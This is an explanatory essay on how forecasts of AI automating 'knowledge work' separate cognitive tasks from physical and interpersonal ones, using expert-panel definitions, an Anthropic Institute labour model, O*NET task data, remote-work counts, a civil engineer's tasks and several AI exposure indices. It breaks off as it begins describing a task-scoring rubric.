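# Can cognitive work be separated from physical and interpersonal work when forecasting automation?

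## What work do forecasts of "knowledge work" automation cover?

Forecasts of automation by artificial intelligence (AI) often cover only cognitive work, meaning work whose inputs and outputs are information, such as drafting a contract or writing software. Forecasters also call it "knowledge work", "white-collar work" or "non-physical work". Most jobs mix it with embodied work, which needs a body on site to lift, inspect or simply be present, and with interpersonal work, which depends on dealings between people, such as calming a patient or winning over a client. To forecast when cognitive work alone will be automated, a forecaster has to separate it from the other two, and it is not obvious that anyone can do this cleanly.

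On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calls this milestone Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), but elsewhere it describes TED-AI as AI that beats top human experts at "virtually all tasks". In August, the AI Futures Project had written "virtually all cognitive tasks".

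The wording of a forecast determines how much of a hospital nurse's job it covers. "White-collar work" ordinarily excludes nursing. "Virtually all cognitive tasks" includes charting and deciding which patient to see first. "Virtually all tasks", read literally, also includes lifting and bathing patients, so the forecast date would depend on robots. The forecasters almost certainly mean something close to "cognitive" each time, but anyone who wants to know which work AI could do by 2028 still has to guess how the forecasts apply to the many jobs that, like nursing, mix these kinds of work.

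### Tasks, occupations and what a forecast claims about them

A task is a piece of work within a job, such as reviewing a contract. An occupation is a kind of job, such as nurse or electrician. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database describes each occupation by its tasks and working conditions, and most research on which jobs AI might affect relies on it. Economists accordingly describe a job as a bundle of tasks.

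*What will our economic future look like?*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, uses a nurse's job to show the public how AI could affect different tasks. The nurse checks on patients, draws blood, triages new arrivals, charts vital signs and orders supplies. AI cannot bathe a patient. It can help her draft discharge instructions or plan the shift's care schedule, which is augmentation. It may chart the vital signs or order the supplies without her, which is automation. It may also bring her new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system triages patients.

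Researchers turn judgments like these into exposure scores, which rate how far AI could speed up or perform a task, or the tasks of a whole occupation. A high score is not a forecast of job loss, since a nurse who finishes charting in half the time may spend longer with patients. Researchers measure observed usage separately, by looking in the logs of AI products for tasks that people already do with AI.

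"AI can do the job", "firms use AI for the job" and "the job is gone" are separate claims, and each may become true years after the one before. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten tried to turn a forecast about the first claim into a bet. The forecaster gave a 25% chance by 2027 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. It is hard to settle a bet on what AI is able to do, so the reader proposed betting on AI's share of knowledge work positions instead. The reader found that the two sides would first have to agree on what "knowledge work" means and whether to count positions created in the meantime.

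Company leaders make claims about both jobs and AI's abilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is a claim about ability. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, criticizes that prediction as too imprecise, restates it in testable terms, and gives the restated version about a 6% chance. The restatement covers white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with only a computer and an internet connection. Such work is a common stand-in for cognitive work, but it leaves out much of the thinking people do elsewhere, such as a doctor's reasoning at the bedside.

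### The expert panel's "primarily non-physical" occupations

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, together with superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Its organisers set out the results of the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They asked about AGI, which they defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

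- In every "primarily non-physical" occupation, whatever the sector, it does better than the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's non-physical tasks, counting only tasks that have economic value. The yardstick is human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The organisers include only the non-physical tasks of occupations that are "primarily non-physical". This excludes a surveyor's site visits, for example, because they are physical tasks, and a plumber's invoicing, because plumbing is a primarily physical occupation. The definition still includes a good deal of interpersonal work. A lawyer who negotiates a settlement or a manager who talks an employee out of resigning handles no objects, so on the plain wording both tasks count, and AI has to beat a very good professional at them or use up part of its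 10% allowance.

The milestone requires AI to surpass professionals in every qualifying occupation, so its date depends on the slowest one. Forecasters therefore need to know whether nursing and primary teaching qualify, since either could easily be the slowest. Someone can say that AI has transformed office work without settling how to classify these jobs, but dating the milestone depends on it, and the organisers name no occupations in the definition.

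The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If this happens, the median expert put it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. These years assume that the event happens before 2100, which is easy to miss when someone quotes "2050" alone. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, though this is imprecise because they are medians of different answers. The event is also defined by majority opinion, so the panel's members at the time would decide whether nursing counts as "primarily non-physical".

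In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute defines the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial AI system outperforms top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version sets a higher bar on each task, because top performance is above the 90th percentile. Its coverage requirement is looser, because it doesn't mention occupations and "the vast majority" of all non-physical tasks could exclude several whole professions. It also sets no limit on cost.

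The same panel gave much earlier dates for software tasks, a narrower kind of work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, where length is the number of hours a human expert would need. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028. Part of the twenty-year gap between 2030 and 2050 comes from the difference between succeeding at a task and outperforming a strong professional. Much of the rest presumably comes from extending the forecast from one field to all of them.

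### The Anthropic Institute's two groups of workers

Economists who model the whole labour market have to assign every worker to a group. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from The Anthropic Institute, uses two. The cognitive group includes managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, whose work AI can affect directly. All other workers, such as construction workers and electricians, are in a group that AI does not affect directly. The cognitive group makes up 62.4% of US workers in the paper's 2025 data. Anthropic's public page calls this group "knowledge workers" and gives its share as 62.2% for 2026.

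The paper gives three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. Each scenario has separate values for how much work AI can affect, how much of that work people actually use it for, and how much of that use is automation, which helpfully keeps claims about ability, use and jobs apart. The amounts are shares of all tasks in the economy, so dividing by 0.624, cognitive work's share of those tasks, converts them to shares of cognitive work. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 50% of all tasks and people use it for 60% of what it can affect, so the share of cognitive work done with AI is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.624, or about 48%.

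| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work that AI can affect | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| Cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Cognitive work that AI does in a person's place | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, against a path without AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
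| Other wages, against a path without AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| GDP, against a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

"Half of knowledge work" means different things in two of these columns. On the public page, AI is capable of half of all knowledge work in the *substantial* scenario, but people use it for less than a fifth. In the paper's abstract, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work in the *extreme* scenario, where it could affect four-fifths. Someone who saw both phrases in the news would reasonably take them for the same forecast, but cognitive employment falls by about 4% in the substantial scenario and by more than 21% in the extreme one.

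Even in the extreme scenario, employment in the group falls by only about half as much as the work that AI takes over. Part of the reason is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 across tasks, and when it is below 1, the scarcer kind of work limits output. So when AI makes some tasks cheap, demand rises for the tasks that still need people, some of which are cognitive.

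The paper's model classes registered nurses as knowledge workers exposed to AI. A footnote to the calibration section lists the occupational families in each group by their codes in the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's scheme for sorting jobs. The cognitive group includes "Healthcare Practitioners and Technical", the family that covers nurses. Yet on its public page, Anthropic says displaced coders and call-centre agents may have to move to jobs "like electrician and nurse", which it describes as less exposed to AI. The paper's main text also illustrates the difficulty of changing groups with a software engineer who cannot immediately become "an electrician or a nurse", although under the footnote's classification an engineer who became a nurse would stay in the same group.

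Taken literally, the model has odd consequences. All workers within a group earn the same wage, so in the extreme scenario registered nurses earn 11.5% less in 2030 than they would without AI, while nursing assistants, whom the government files under "Healthcare Support", earn about 34% more. Surgeons, cashiers and mail carriers also count as cognitive workers, but medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recordings, are in the group whose work AI does not touch. The economists also assume that in the long run AI will be able to do all the cognitive group's work. For nurses, that would have to include bathing patients, the task Anthropic chose as an example of what AI cannot do.

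This damages the model less than it might appear, at least for totals up to 2030. Korinek and colleagues concede that any two-way split is a simplification and that many occupations involve some cognitive work. But their split does separate the workers who now use AI from those who mostly do not. A measure built from logs of Claude use scores occupations by the share of task time that goes to tasks where people already use Claude substantially for work, and it averages 0.22 in the cognitive group and 0.01 in the other. They stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid advances in robotics. The model cannot support claims about particular occupations near the boundary, such as the advice to "become a nurse".

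The economists narrowed knowledge work further, perhaps unintentionally, when they surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, ranging from writing routine business emails (which 53% said it could already do) to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery (12%). They converted the number of tasks into a share of knowledge work, with all eight counting as 95%. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight by 2030. Respondents who expected all eight would therefore count as forecasting that AI can do 95% of the work of the entire cognitive group, including nurses and cashiers, although the questions were about emails, software and discoveries.

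### The Automated Coder and the employer's choice

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the AI Futures Project's nearest milestone, the Automated Coder, without sorting tasks into types. It is an AI for which the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company doesn't have to fire anyone, since it may well prefer to keep both the AI and the engineers, who may still be adding a lot.

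One occupation at one company is a small part of knowledge work, but the forecasters care about it because they expect automated coding to speed up AI research. Faster research would lead to the Superhuman AI Researcher (roughly, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI) and later to TED-AI. Their date for automating white-collar work in general therefore depends heavily on how soon AI takes over the work of AI companies.

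Their August forecast rests mainly on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simple version of the method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. With a present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound based on a METR study, the same calculation gives 2030. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI automates more coding tasks, so the forecast dates are earlier.

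A commenter on the AI Futures Project post raised an objection to this method that seems right. However much AI multiplies the output of human coders, it would have no output to multiply if there were no coders, so evidence of a speed-up is weak evidence that AI can work without them. A reply in the thread defended the extrapolation by arguing that augmentation will turn into automation as AI gradually takes on more of the work until it does all of it. This is at least plausible for coding, because AI systems already carry out whole pieces of a programming job. It is less obvious for occupations in which one part of the work is very different from the rest.

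The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. The part of Kokotajlo's forecast based on coding uplift, which has about half the weight, had a median of October 2027 and an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. Kokotajlo said all three methods gave basically the same answer, so late 2027 is a fair reading of his overall August median. Brendan Halstead was more cautious, giving a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

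The November update shortened the outlook further. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. In response, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The Automated Coder comes before the researcher in their model, so this implies an Automated Coder in 2027 or earlier.

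These dates have moved a lot within a year, and some of the movement comes from the modelling. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the AI Futures Project's earlier model because a single parameter, which governs whether the length of task that AI can handle grows faster than exponentially, could shift the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The project added its newer methods partly to avoid that dependence. METR's own model uses yet another threshold, the automation of 99% of AI research and development, which is a share of one field's work.

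### Where each line falls

Most of the gap between a median of 2050 and a 35–65% chance before 2028 comes from disagreement about the speed of AI progress and from six months of new evidence that the panel did not have. Differences in definition do not explain it. TED-AI is, if anything, the harder milestone, because it must match top experts and not just the 90th percentile. The panel also requires commercial release, a cost limit and a majority vote, but these could hardly add two decades. The definitions do matter for what would have happened to workers by the forecast date.

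These sources treat nursing differently. If the panel counts nursing as primarily non-physical, its definition of AGI covers a nurse's charting and triage but not bathing patients. If it doesn't, AGI could arrive by that definition without changing any part of a nurse's job. The Anthropic Institute classifies whole occupations, and counts nurses as exposed but nursing assistants as not. The Automated Coder doesn't directly concern nursing, but its test can be applied to a hospital by asking whether it would rather give up its nurses or its AI. A hospital choosing today would keep the nurses, and could do so without sorting their tasks into cognitive and physical.

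## Can the tasks in occupational data be sorted into cognitive, physical and interpersonal?

A forecaster who uses the expert panel's definition of AGI needs someone to list each occupation's tasks and decide which are non-physical, though a hospital choosing between its nurses and its AI does not. The O\*NET database is the obvious place to start. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review for the O\*NET programme, examined 19 studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used the database.

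### What O\*NET contains

Civil engineers make a good test case because they work at desks, visit sites and deal with other people a lot. O\*NET OnLine, the database's public website, lists 17 task statements for them, from computing loads to testing soil. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, which builds on the database, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) count 18,796 occupation-task pairs across 923 occupations, or about 20 tasks per occupation.

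Most of the information comes from people who do the work. The Department of Labor asks them whether each task is part of their job, how important it is and how often they do it. It then publishes an importance score out of 100 and labels each task "core" or "supplemental". The label also depends on how many workers say they do the task, so two tasks with the same score can have different labels. In O\*NET OnLine's *Civil Engineering Technologists and Technicians*, reading blueprints and inspecting the project site both score 78, but the first is a core task and the second is supplemental. A researcher who counted only core tasks would miss the technicians' site inspections.

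A second group of answers covers "work context", the conditions in which people work. All the civil engineers in the survey use email every day, 75% work indoors in a controlled environment every day, and 76% have face-to-face discussions every day. Of these engineers, 48% report high responsibility for other workers' results, and 43% say the consequences of an error would be extremely serious. Another question covers responsibility for other people's health and safety.

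These answers describe the occupation as a whole. The database doesn't link the daily face-to-face discussions to any of the 17 tasks, although they surely matter more for running a construction site than for computing a load. Mouchel and colleagues faced this problem when they asked language models to rate tasks. They gave the models the same six work-context answers for every task in an occupation, and had to instruct the models not to let those answers override the task description.

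These data are good by the standards of survey data. Putka and colleagues prefer them to job adverts, which they compare to marketing material and which are not held to a common standard. They concede that adverts are more up to date and capture differences between positions that are lost in an occupation's average.

### What O\*NET leaves out

O\*NET has no measurements of how long each task takes, so researchers approximate it. Some give core tasks more weight than supplemental ones, some convert the relevance and frequency ratings into shares of working time, and Anthropic's usage measure relies on Claude's estimates of the time. All of these methods involve some guesswork. For example, an engineer may answer a contractor's questions for ten minutes every day and work on a design for one full week a month, and frequency alone would make the questions look like the bigger part of the job.

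The database also doesn't record the order of tasks or which tasks depend on others. An engineer who inspects a site checks it against a design, which is based on earlier calculations and soil tests. O\*NET does link similar tasks in different occupations. In O\*NET OnLine's *Job Duties Custom List 17-2051.00*, the tasks related to a civil engineer's site inspection include a vet's inspection of animal housing and a robotics technician's inspection of installation sites, but not the engineer's own design work.

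Putka and colleagues think this matters for anyone who adds up task scores, because performance in a job may not be the sum of performance on its parts. They add that industrial psychologists count behaviour outside the listed tasks, called contextual performance, as part of doing a job well. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect that behaviour much less, and suspect that studies based on tasks alone have overstated what AI can do.

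The last big gap in occupational data is that they hide differences between workers in the same occupation. O\*NET OnLine lists county engineers, structural engineers and railroad design consultants under "civil engineer" and gives them all the same task list. *Putting Tasks to the Test* (Autor and Handel, 2013) measured these differences using a survey that asked US workers about their own tasks, with 1,333 workers in the main analysis. The correlations between workers' answers and the answers predicted from their detailed occupations ranged from 0.60 to 0.79. Squaring them shows that occupation accounted for 36% to 62% of the variation in answers.

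The rest of the variation is between people with the same occupation. Some of it must be noise from a short survey, but not all of it, because workers' own answers helped to predict their wages even after Autor and Handel controlled for the average answers in their occupations. In *Work Tasks That Can Be Done from Home*, Adams, Boneva and colleagues used large surveys in the US and UK and found that the share of tasks people could do from home also varied considerably both within and between occupations.

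### The categories of 2003

Most economists who sort tasks still start from a scheme that Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) devised in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* to explain why demand for graduates rose as computers spread. The scheme separates manual tasks from tasks that process information. It also separates routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules, from nonroutine tasks, for which nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down.

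Bookkeeping was therefore routine and cognitive, and moving a windshield into place on an assembly line was routine and manual. Driving through city traffic was nonroutine, and so was reading a scrawled cheque, which is easy for most adults but was hard to write rules for.

This scheme has no separate category for interpersonal work. Autor and colleagues classed "complex communications" as nonroutine cognitive tasks, along with creative work and general problem-solving. Their test was whether a programmer could write rules for the task, and in 2003 programmers could not do that for negotiating a contract or designing a bridge. Autor and colleagues also expected computers to help with both kinds of work in the same way, by making information easier to get for the people doing it.

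They did measure analytic and interactive tasks separately, using the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O\*NET's predecessor, for which government examiners observed workplaces and scored the jobs. The analytic measure was an occupation's need for mathematics, and the interactive measure was how far it involved directing, controlling and planning activities. From 1970 to 1998, US employment shifted towards occupations high on both, by 6.8 percentile points on the analytic measure and 11.5 on the interactive one, and away from routine cognitive work by 8.7 points. But the interactive measure is mostly about management, so it would hardly register other interpersonal work, such as a nurse calming a frightened patient.

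Autor and Handel's survey, ten years later, still had no interpersonal category. They counted time spent supervising people towards an "abstract" score, alongside mathematics and reading long documents. They used face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers or students only to judge whether a job was routine, treating a lack of contact as a sign that it was. Their physical category was so broad that it included standing, and so would cover a teacher at a whiteboard. On that definition, 60% of workers, and a third of college graduates, spent at least half their time on physical tasks.

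The 2003 scheme is poorly suited to forecasting AI because modern AI systems learn from examples and don't need anyone to write the rules. Autor and colleagues wrote that very few computer technologies could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments, and AI now does both. The line between routine and nonroutine work was a good guide to what computers could do in the 1990s, but the "nonroutine cognitive" category includes both designing a bridge and negotiating over who pays for it, so a forecast that uses the category can't separate cognitive work from interpersonal work.

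Autor and colleagues also called it a fallacy to assume that a computer has to reproduce everything a person does to take over a task, a warning that applies to any sorting of tasks. Cash machines replaced many of the functions of bank tellers, though they couldn't verify a signature or make polite conversation. Someone sorting tasks before cash machines would reasonably have called paying out money interpersonal work, because banks then did it across a counter.

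### Two counts of remote-feasible work

Because "cognitive" is hard to define, researchers often count remote-feasible work instead, meaning work that needs only a computer and an internet connection. The best-known count is in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. They classified whole occupations using survey answers in O\*NET, ruling out any occupation that met at least one of a list of conditions. For example, they ruled out an occupation if the average worker used email less than once a month or dealt with violent people at least once a week, or if most workers were outdoors every day. They counted the remaining occupations, which made up 37% of US jobs and about 46% of all wages, as work that people could do entirely from home.

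In January 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried labelling tasks instead, because it wanted to know what would happen to the economy if AI automated all remote work. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to classify whether someone could do each O\*NET task remotely, based on the task's description, and checked a small random selection by hand. GPT-4o labelled 34% of the tasks as ones that can be done remotely.

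The 34% is a share of tasks and the 37% is a share of jobs, so the first does not confirm the second. Epoch AI classed all five of the most important tasks as remote in only about 13% of occupations, and all three of the most important in only 18%. It was surprised by the gap between these figures and the 37%, and attributes it to the pandemic temporarily lowering the standard for doing a job adequately from home. Doctors saw patients by video because the alternative was often not seeing them at all, so a count made in 2020 would naturally be high.

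Different standards probably explain part of the gap, but the two methods would disagree even with the same standard. An occupation passes Dingel and Neiman's test unless its average working conditions rule it out, so one with a few essential site visits can pass easily. For an occupation to be in Epoch AI's 13%, five tasks must all pass. Dingel and Neiman's figure is also a share of jobs, so an occupation with a million workers counts for far more than one with ten thousand, whereas Epoch AI's is a share of occupations.

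Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how well work separates by occupation. If remote-feasible tasks were scattered at random, with each task having a 34% chance of being one, about 0.5% of occupations (0.34⁵) would have five out of five and about 4% would have three out of three. If every occupation were either wholly remote-feasible or not at all, both figures would be about 34%. The actual figures are 13% and 18%, so remote-feasible tasks cluster in certain occupations, but far from completely.

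If occupations have task lists of similar length, at least three-fifths of remote-feasible tasks are in mixed occupations, where at least one of the five most important tasks is not remote-feasible. The 13% of occupations that pass the five-task test would contain at most 13% of all tasks, which leaves at least 21 points of the 34% of tasks that are remote-feasible in mixed occupations. A forecast about "remote jobs" therefore leaves out most remote-feasible work, and a forecast about "remote tasks" covers a lot of work in jobs that AI could not do from a data centre.

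Neither count treats interpersonal work separately. Negotiating over video and working on a spreadsheet are both remote-feasible. *Occupation teleworkability indices* (2020), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, uses two indices. One measures whether physical constraints stop people in an occupation from working remotely, and the other measures how much social interaction is typical of it. The paper treats extensive social interaction as something that may make remote work harder but doesn't rule it out. This approach seems more honest, though it gives a forecaster two numbers instead of a single dividing line.

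### A civil engineer's tasks under three rules

The two counts classify civil engineers differently. 100reasonstoavoidme (2025), a blog that warns students off mechanical engineering, reproduces some of Dingel and Neiman's classifications. In these, civil engineers and mechanical drafters can work entirely from home, but mechanical engineers cannot. This is odd, because civil engineers oversee the building of dams and harbours. Presumably the mechanical engineers' average answer to some question fell just on the wrong side of a cut-off.

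Civil engineers pass because of the answers on working conditions. Virginia Career VIEW's *Civil Engineers*, a page on a state careers website, gives their O\*NET scores as 100 out of 100 for email and 88 for working indoors in a controlled environment, as one would expect of an office job. They also score 95.2 for face-to-face discussions, but Dingel and Neiman did not count those against a job.

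Civil engineers would almost certainly fail Epoch AI's test. O\*NET OnLine appears to list tasks in order of importance, and the second and third for civil engineers are managing activities at the project site and inspecting it.

The table applies three rules to all 17 tasks:

- **Remote:** the task is remote-feasible, video calls included.
- **Site:** somebody, not necessarily the engineer, has to be at the site or handle materials.
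- **People:** the task isn't complete until particular people, such as a contractor or a planning board, have taken part.

| Task (shortened from O\*NET) | Remote? | Site? | People? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct engineering activities and ensure they comply with regulations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manage construction, operations or maintenance at the project site | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect project sites | No | Yes | No |
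| Compute loads, grades, water flow or material stress | Yes | No | No |
| Plan and design transport or hydraulic systems with design software | Yes | No | No |
| Give technical advice to industrial or managerial staff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Analyse survey reports, maps, blueprints and aerial photographs | Yes | No | No |
| Direct or participate in surveying | Depends | Yes | Depends |
| Estimate quantities and costs | Yes | No | No |
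| Prepare or present public reports | Depends | No | Depends |
| Design energy-efficient or environmentally sound structures | Yes | No | No |
| Test soils or materials | No | Yes | No |
| Identify environmental risks and plan how to manage them | Depends | Depends | No |
| Study traffic patterns or environmental conditions | Depends | Depends | No |
| Develop or implement ways to clean up contaminated sites | Depends | Depends | Depends |
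| Design systems to dispose of toxic waste | Yes | No | No |
| Use drones to survey, inspect and monitor sites | Depends | Yes | No |

Six tasks are desk work under every rule: the calculations, the three kinds of design, the analysis of survey data and the cost estimates. Probably no one would object to calling them cognitive. Inspecting sites and testing soils are just as clearly embodied, though that doesn't make them unskilled or even mostly manual. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, an update of the 2003 study, distinguish tasks from skills, which are capabilities of the worker. An engineer inspecting a bridge uses almost entirely mental skills, but the task requires someone to be at the bridge.

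The choice of rule matters for the other nine tasks. Directing engineering activities and giving technical advice are remote-feasible, so Epoch AI's method would probably group them with the calculations, but they are interpersonal under the people rule. Running a construction site is both embodied and interpersonal. A lenient judge might call it remote-feasible, since someone could run a site by phone and video for a few weeks in an emergency. Epoch AI suspects that this kind of standard was behind the 2020 figure.

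Three tasks change category because each joins two different activities with "or". O\*NET combines preparing a public report, which is desk work, with presenting it to a hostile public meeting, which is not. It also combines directing a survey with participating in one, and developing a clean-up with implementing it. A person or language model that must give each task a single label has to ignore one of the two activities.

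The classification of another three tasks depends on who collects the information and with what equipment. A traffic study is remote-feasible if the city already has cameras at the junction. The drone task overlaps almost completely with the ordinary site inspection, and an engineer may well get much the same information from either. But walking round the site is embodied work, while studying drone footage that a technician has collected is remote-feasible. A firm can therefore move work from one category to the other by buying a drone, without any progress in AI.

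Between 8 and 14 of the 17 tasks (47% to 82%) are remote-feasible, depending on how one classifies the six doubtful cases. Excluding tasks that depend on particular people lowers the strict count of 8 to 6 (35%). The shares also depend on how the Department of Labor divides the job into tasks. Three of the 17 statements are about design, and combining them into one would lower the strict share to 6 of 15 (40%), even though the work would be the same. These percentages are shares of tasks, not of working time. O\*NET's finding that 76% of civil engineers sit for more than half their time suggests that desk work takes up more of the job than the strict counts imply.

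These choices matter under the expert panel's definition of AGI. If civil engineering counts as "primarily non-physical", the site rule leaves between 9 and 12 non-physical tasks, and AI has to do better than a 90th-percentile engineer on at least 90% of them. With 9 tasks, AI has to succeed at all of them, including directing engineering activities and advising managers. With 12, it could fail at one, so it would still have to succeed at directing or advising.

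## How are AI exposure indices built?

Researchers who build AI exposure indices mostly score work by what AI could do with it, without first sorting tasks into cognitive, physical and interpersonal ones. Whether physical or interpersonal tasks get low scores depends on which list the researchers scored and who did the judging, so an index usually sorts the tasks without anyone intending it to.

Putka and colleagues' review for O\*NET groups the 19 core studies by what they start from and what they score. Each study starts from either AI's capabilities or logs of what people do with AI. It then scores tasks, the abilities and skills that jobs require, or job adverts, and usually combines those scores into one for each occupation. Eleven studies score tasks, seven of them starting from capabilities and four from logs. Four score abilities and skills. The last four use adverts, mostly to see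 how many employers ask for AI skills, which is useful for studying hiring but shows little about which tasks AI can do.

### Frey and Osborne: judging whole occupations

The best-known early index scored whole occupations rather than individual tasks. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, with the help of machine-learning researchers, labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing the ones they were surest about. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the label from nine O\*NET ratings, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations.

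The nine ratings cover abilities and working conditions that Frey and Osborne expected to make work hard to automate. Three concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and working in cramped or awkward positions), two concern creativity, and four are interpersonal (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others). Frey and Osborne thus separated physical from interpersonal work but treated both as obstacles to automation. They did not treat physical work that needed little dexterity as an obstacle. None of the ratings covers accountability for results, so an accountability role could affect an occupation's score only incidentally.

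The theory has not held up well. Frey and Osborne's scores, which were highest for office support and for installation, maintenance and repair, reflect what well-informed people expected in 2013. According to *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief from the ILO, the UN's labour agency, experts at the time assumed that most creative, social and nonroutine cognitive tasks would stay beyond AI's abilities, but newer indices rate writing and analysis as highly exposed.

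### Felten, Raj and Seamans: matching AI to abilities

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, in several papers from 2018 onwards, scored human abilities instead. They took ten AI applications, such as image recognition, translation and language modelling, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that tracked progress in AI. To describe what work requires, they used O\*NET's 52 abilities, which range from inductive reasoning to arm–hand steadiness. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, judged whether each application was related to each ability. An ability's exposure is the sum of its links to the ten applications.

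The occupation's score is a weighted average of these exposures, where the weight is the ability's importance in the occupation multiplied by how much of it the occupation requires:

occupation score = Σ (ability exposure × importance × prevalence) / Σ (importance × prevalence)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that oral comprehension has an exposure of 6 and arm–hand steadiness an exposure of 1. An occupation that needs only these two abilities, with weights of 3 and 1, scores (6 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 4.75. With the weights reversed, it scores 2.25. Physical work is therefore included in the calculation and lowers the average, because the ten applications have little to do with steady hands.

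By contrast, a job that consists of difficult conversations can look highly exposed because it involves a lot of talking. O\*NET classifies negotiation and persuasion as "skills", and Felten and his co-authors used only "abilities", so their index measures dealing with people largely as understanding speech and speaking clearly. AI is good at both. The index also leaves out accountability, because it isn't an ability.

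Felten and his co-authors described themselves as agnostic about whether AI would replace workers or help them. The accountancy firm PwC later tried to distinguish the two by adding an index from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that measures how far AI would complement workers in each occupation. Among the more exposed half of occupations, PwC counted those above 0.5 on the IMF's index as augmented and the rest as automated. The IMF's index draws on O\*NET's work-context answers, including responsibility for other people's health and the consequences of an error, so it is one of the few measures that quantify accountability. However, it scores whole occupations and doesn't identify which tasks carry the responsibility.

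A newer index of this type, by Chopra and colleagues in 2025, matches more than 13,000 AI tools to more than 32,000 skills. Putka and colleagues could not work out where the list of skills came from. Chopra and colleagues cite two sources for it, including O\*NET, but neither contains a list that detailed.

### Webb: matching patents to tasks

In a 2019 paper, Michael Webb measured exposure using patent text rather than people's opinions. He used keywords such as "neural network" to find AI patents and extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from their titles. He also extracted verb-noun pairs from O\*NET's task statements. A task scores highly if similar pairs appear often in AI patents. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency.

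Under this method, a task counts as exposed if people have patented AI that does something similar, so physical tasks can qualify as easily as any others. Webb built separate indices for robots and ordinary software, which presumably cover much of the physical and clerical work, but the ILO notes that his AI index still gives production workers raised scores. Interpersonal tasks count only if someone has filed a patent whose title mentions them, which is plausible for scheduling a meeting, much less so for reassuring a patient, and very unlikely for taking legal responsibility for something.

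Patents are an imperfect basis for an index because many patented inventions never reach the market, and companies often don't patent their AI models. An index based on patents from before 2020 also leaves out much of what language models now do.

### Eloundou and colleagues: scoring tasks with a rubric

In 2018, Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock had raters score 2,069 of O\*NET's "detailed work activities" on 23 criteria for whether machine learning could do them. These activities are more general than tasks and recur across occupations. In 2023, Rock and three researchers at OpenAI wrote the rubric that became the standard.

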